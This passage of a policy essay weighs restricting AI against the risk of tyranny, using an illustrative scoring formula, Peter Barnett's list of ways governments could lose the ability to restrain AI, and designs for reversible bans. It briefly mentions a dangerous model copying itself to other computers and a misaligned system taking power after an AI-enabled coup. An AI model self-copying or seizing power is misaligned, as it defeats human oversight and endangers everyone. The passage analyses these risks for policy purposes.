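Let *p* be the chance of an AI disaster such as human extinction, *t* the chance of lasting tyranny by any route, and *w* how bad the tyranny is relative to the disaster. Each path then has a score of

*p* + *w* × *t*,

and a lower score is better. The figures below are purely illustrative.

| Path | *p* | *t* | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 3% | 13 | 19 |
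| Restriction that makes tyranny more likely | 6% | 5% | 11 | 21 |
| Restriction that makes tyranny less likely | 6% | 2% | 8 | 12 |

In the second row, the restriction is better than doing nothing if tyranny is as bad as the AI disaster, but worse if tyranny is three times as bad. The two options are equally bad at *w* = 2, which is the fall in *p* (4 points) divided by the rise in *t* (2 points). People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about the restriction if they differ on how bad tyranny is relative to the AI disaster. The restriction in the last row is better than doing nothing at any *w* because it makes both outcomes less likely.

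Small changes in *t* can change which choice is better. The restriction would be the better choice for any *w* below 4 if it raised *t* only to 4%, but only for a *w* below 1 if it raised *t* to 7%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a lasting tyranny to within a few percentage points, so a legislature can't use the formula to decide how to vote. The formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about.

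The most important disagreement is over whether a restriction would raise or lower *t*. Suppose that 2.5 percentage points of the original 3% come from AI-enabled takeovers and 0.5 from everything else. If a ban cuts the 2.5 to 1 by preventing anyone from having the most powerful AI, but adds 1 point through its enforcement powers, the total falls to 2.5%. If enforcement adds 3 points, the total rises to 4.5%. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty would carry less authoritarian risk than the current path, which in effect places it in the last row of the table. They don't give figures, but the claim is plausible for a treaty that really binds governments. It is much less plausible for a ban that exempts the armed forces, because such a ban could increase both kinds of risk.

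Developers and governments can also guard against coups without a restriction. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and let independent experts check models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that nobody command enough of it to seize power. Forethought thinks such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now. If they cut *t* from 3% to 1% without any ban, the first path would score 11 at *w* = 1, the same as the restriction in the second row, and would be the better choice at any higher *w*. But most of these safeguards would also work alongside a restriction.

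### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *p* and *t* as separate, but one disaster can lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong version of Forethought's report, argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it to do the job and can't easily use humans to control it. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. A human coup could therefore end in an AI takeover, and measures against coups might lower *p* as well as *t*.

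It also leaves out time. If the risk is 1% during a ten-year pause and 9% afterwards, *p* is still about 10%, the same as without the pause. A pause lowers *p* only if something improves in the meantime, such as safety research or international cooperation. The same is true of *t*, since a tyrant could misuse advanced AI just as well ten years later unless governments have used the delay to build better safeguards.

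War is also missing from the comparison, though either restricting AI or not restricting it could lead to war. Enforcing a global ban might mean attacking a country that refused to join. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect an AI race to make nuclear war more likely, because AI could help locate submarines and missiles, which might tempt one side to strike first. AI could also leave leaders less time to recognise a false alarm. They can't say whether nuclear escalation is more likely under a race or under a policy in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

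The score also leaves out the benefits of AI and terrible but temporary tyrannies. A restriction might score slightly better on *p* and *t* while holding back medicines that would save millions of lives. Unrestricted AI might help dozens of governments become more repressive without making any of them permanent.

### Two ways to lose the choice

Both sides in this debate warn about losing options. Critics of a pause fear that it could become a permanent ban. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments that delay could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. He describes 15 ways this could happen, in four groups. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty. He is not Matthew Barnett, who argued that a long pause might need a police state.

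| What fails | How it might happen | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | Smugglers and ordinary sales spread chips to unknown owners, new factories open, or someone learns to fool the monitoring | Difficult once chips have spread, but they can repair the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Researchers find more efficient methods, or developers train one model across many small sites | Almost impossible to undo better methods |
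| Control of dangerous models | Someone builds one, its files leak, or it copies itself to other computers | Almost impossible |
| Political support | People come to depend on AI, companies lobby against limits, or the United States and China go to war | Sometimes |

Dangerous models are the only group in which he rates every failure as almost impossible to reverse. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained. Governments would then have to monitor how people use even small numbers of chips, which is much more intrusive than controlling the largest training runs.

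Governments may get no warning before it is too late to act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, but he doesn't ask them to halt AI yet. He recommends tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, keeping chip factories concentrated in a few countries, requiring developers to report their models' abilities, and starting talks with China.

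Both warnings can be true if the result of a ban depends on when it starts. Otherwise, they seem to contradict each other. If better methods will soon make AI impossible to control, a permanent ban can't last. If a ban could last forever, governments must be able to control AI for a very long time, so there is less need to hurry. But an early ban that also stopped research might keep the technology controllable for generations, while a late one might fail within a few years. In that case, an early ban would give the most protection but also carry the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

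The losses also differ in how reversible they are. People can repeal a ban if they still control their government, but they can't uninvent a training method or recall a model that thousands of strangers have copied. This favors restricting first, though less so if the enforcement system might prevent repeal.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will one day want to halt AI, and a 40% chance that by then they won't be able to. Delaying restrictions then carries a 20% chance that governments will want a halt and be unable to impose it. If an early pause has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, delay is twice as likely to deprive people of the choice they want. But one loss may be much worse than the other, and these numbers are as invented as the others.

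Peter Barnett's cheaper steps are an attractive compromise with a serious drawback. He writes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same systems as halting it, and officials could misuse them just as easily. Chips that stop working unless they report their location would be useful to both treaty inspectors and secret police. He also wants fewer chips sold directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large companies. This would make chips easier to track but give those companies more power over everyone else.

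### Making a restriction easier to undo

Lawmakers can write a restriction so that it is less likely to become permanent or useful to a tyrant. Each of the usual methods prevents some of the ways a restriction could lead to disaster, but also reduces the protection it provides.

| Design | What it helps prevent | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A permanent ban, and powers that outlast their purpose | The ban may end while AI is still dangerous |
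| Stated condition for lifting | A halt that continues out of habit or fear | Officials may wrongly decide that the condition is met |
| Narrow scope | Abuse of power over ordinary people, and loss of useful AI | Dangerous work outside the definition continues |
| Powers split among several bodies | Control of enforcement by one leader or country | Speed in an emergency |
| Courts and publicity | Secret or political misuse of enforcement | Secrecy that helps inspectors catch cheats |
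| Acting late | Years of unnecessary enforcement and delay | Possibly the ability to restrain AI at all |

An expiry date works only if legislators are willing to let the law lapse, and the American record on surveillance laws is discouraging. Suppose a ban needs renewal every five years and has an 80% chance each time. It has about a 33% chance of surviving five votes and an 11% chance of surviving ten. If the chance of each renewal is 95%, as it might be when nobody wants the blame for a disaster, those figures rise to 77% and 60%. The lower rate worries supporters of a ban, because the ban will probably end too soon if safety research needs 25 years. A known expiry date also encourages companies to stockpile chips to use when the ban ends, which makes a sudden jump in AI more likely.

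A ban that ends when a condition is met avoids the problem of choosing an end date. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are reasonable, but neither comes with a test, so a government could keep the ban forever by saying that the consensus wasn't broad enough. A precise test would be harder to abuse in this way but easier to pass by mistake. If examiners wrongly approve 5% of unsafe systems and ten developers each submit one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is approved. A government could combine a date with a condition by letting the ban lapse unless an independent panel finds, every few years, that the condition is still unmet.

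Narrow scope may be the most useful protection for ordinary people. A law that covers only the largest training runs, and leaves existing AI alone, gives officials little reason to investigate what anyone says to a chatbot. It also lets doctors and scientists keep the tools they have, so they lose less by going without better ones. But a narrow law is easier to get around. Developers might train a model across many small sites, or get dangerous results from a permitted model by letting it run longer on each problem. Lawmakers would then have to widen the law, probably repeatedly if the ban were long.

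Splitting power makes abuse harder because several people have to agree to it. If three bodies must approve any use of force, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1%. But if each has a 90% chance of approving a justified request, the chance that all three approve it is only 73%. The protection against abuse also disappears if one party or one president controls all three. Lawmakers need to decide whether all three must agree to *renew* the ban, which makes it easy to end, or to *lift* it, which lets any one of them keep it in place.

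Courts and publicity mainly help against abuses that people would object to if they knew about them. Peter Barnett wants legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and the same protection for inspectors' staff would help expose officials who misuse their powers. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a public list of suspected sites would warn the people running them, and a detailed account of forbidden research might teach someone how to do it. A court could review such evidence in private and publish its ruling by a set deadline, though this works only if the government obeys that deadline.

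Acting late instead reduces several of these dangers. It shortens how long officials hold unusual powers, lets people benefit from AI for longer, and gives researchers better systems to study, so it appeals to anyone who mainly fears a permanent ban. But if chips and dangerous models have spread by then, the police may have to search homes and small offices for things that inspectors could once have found in a few dozen data centres. A late ban might therefore be shorter than an early one but give a would-be tyrant more powers to abuse.
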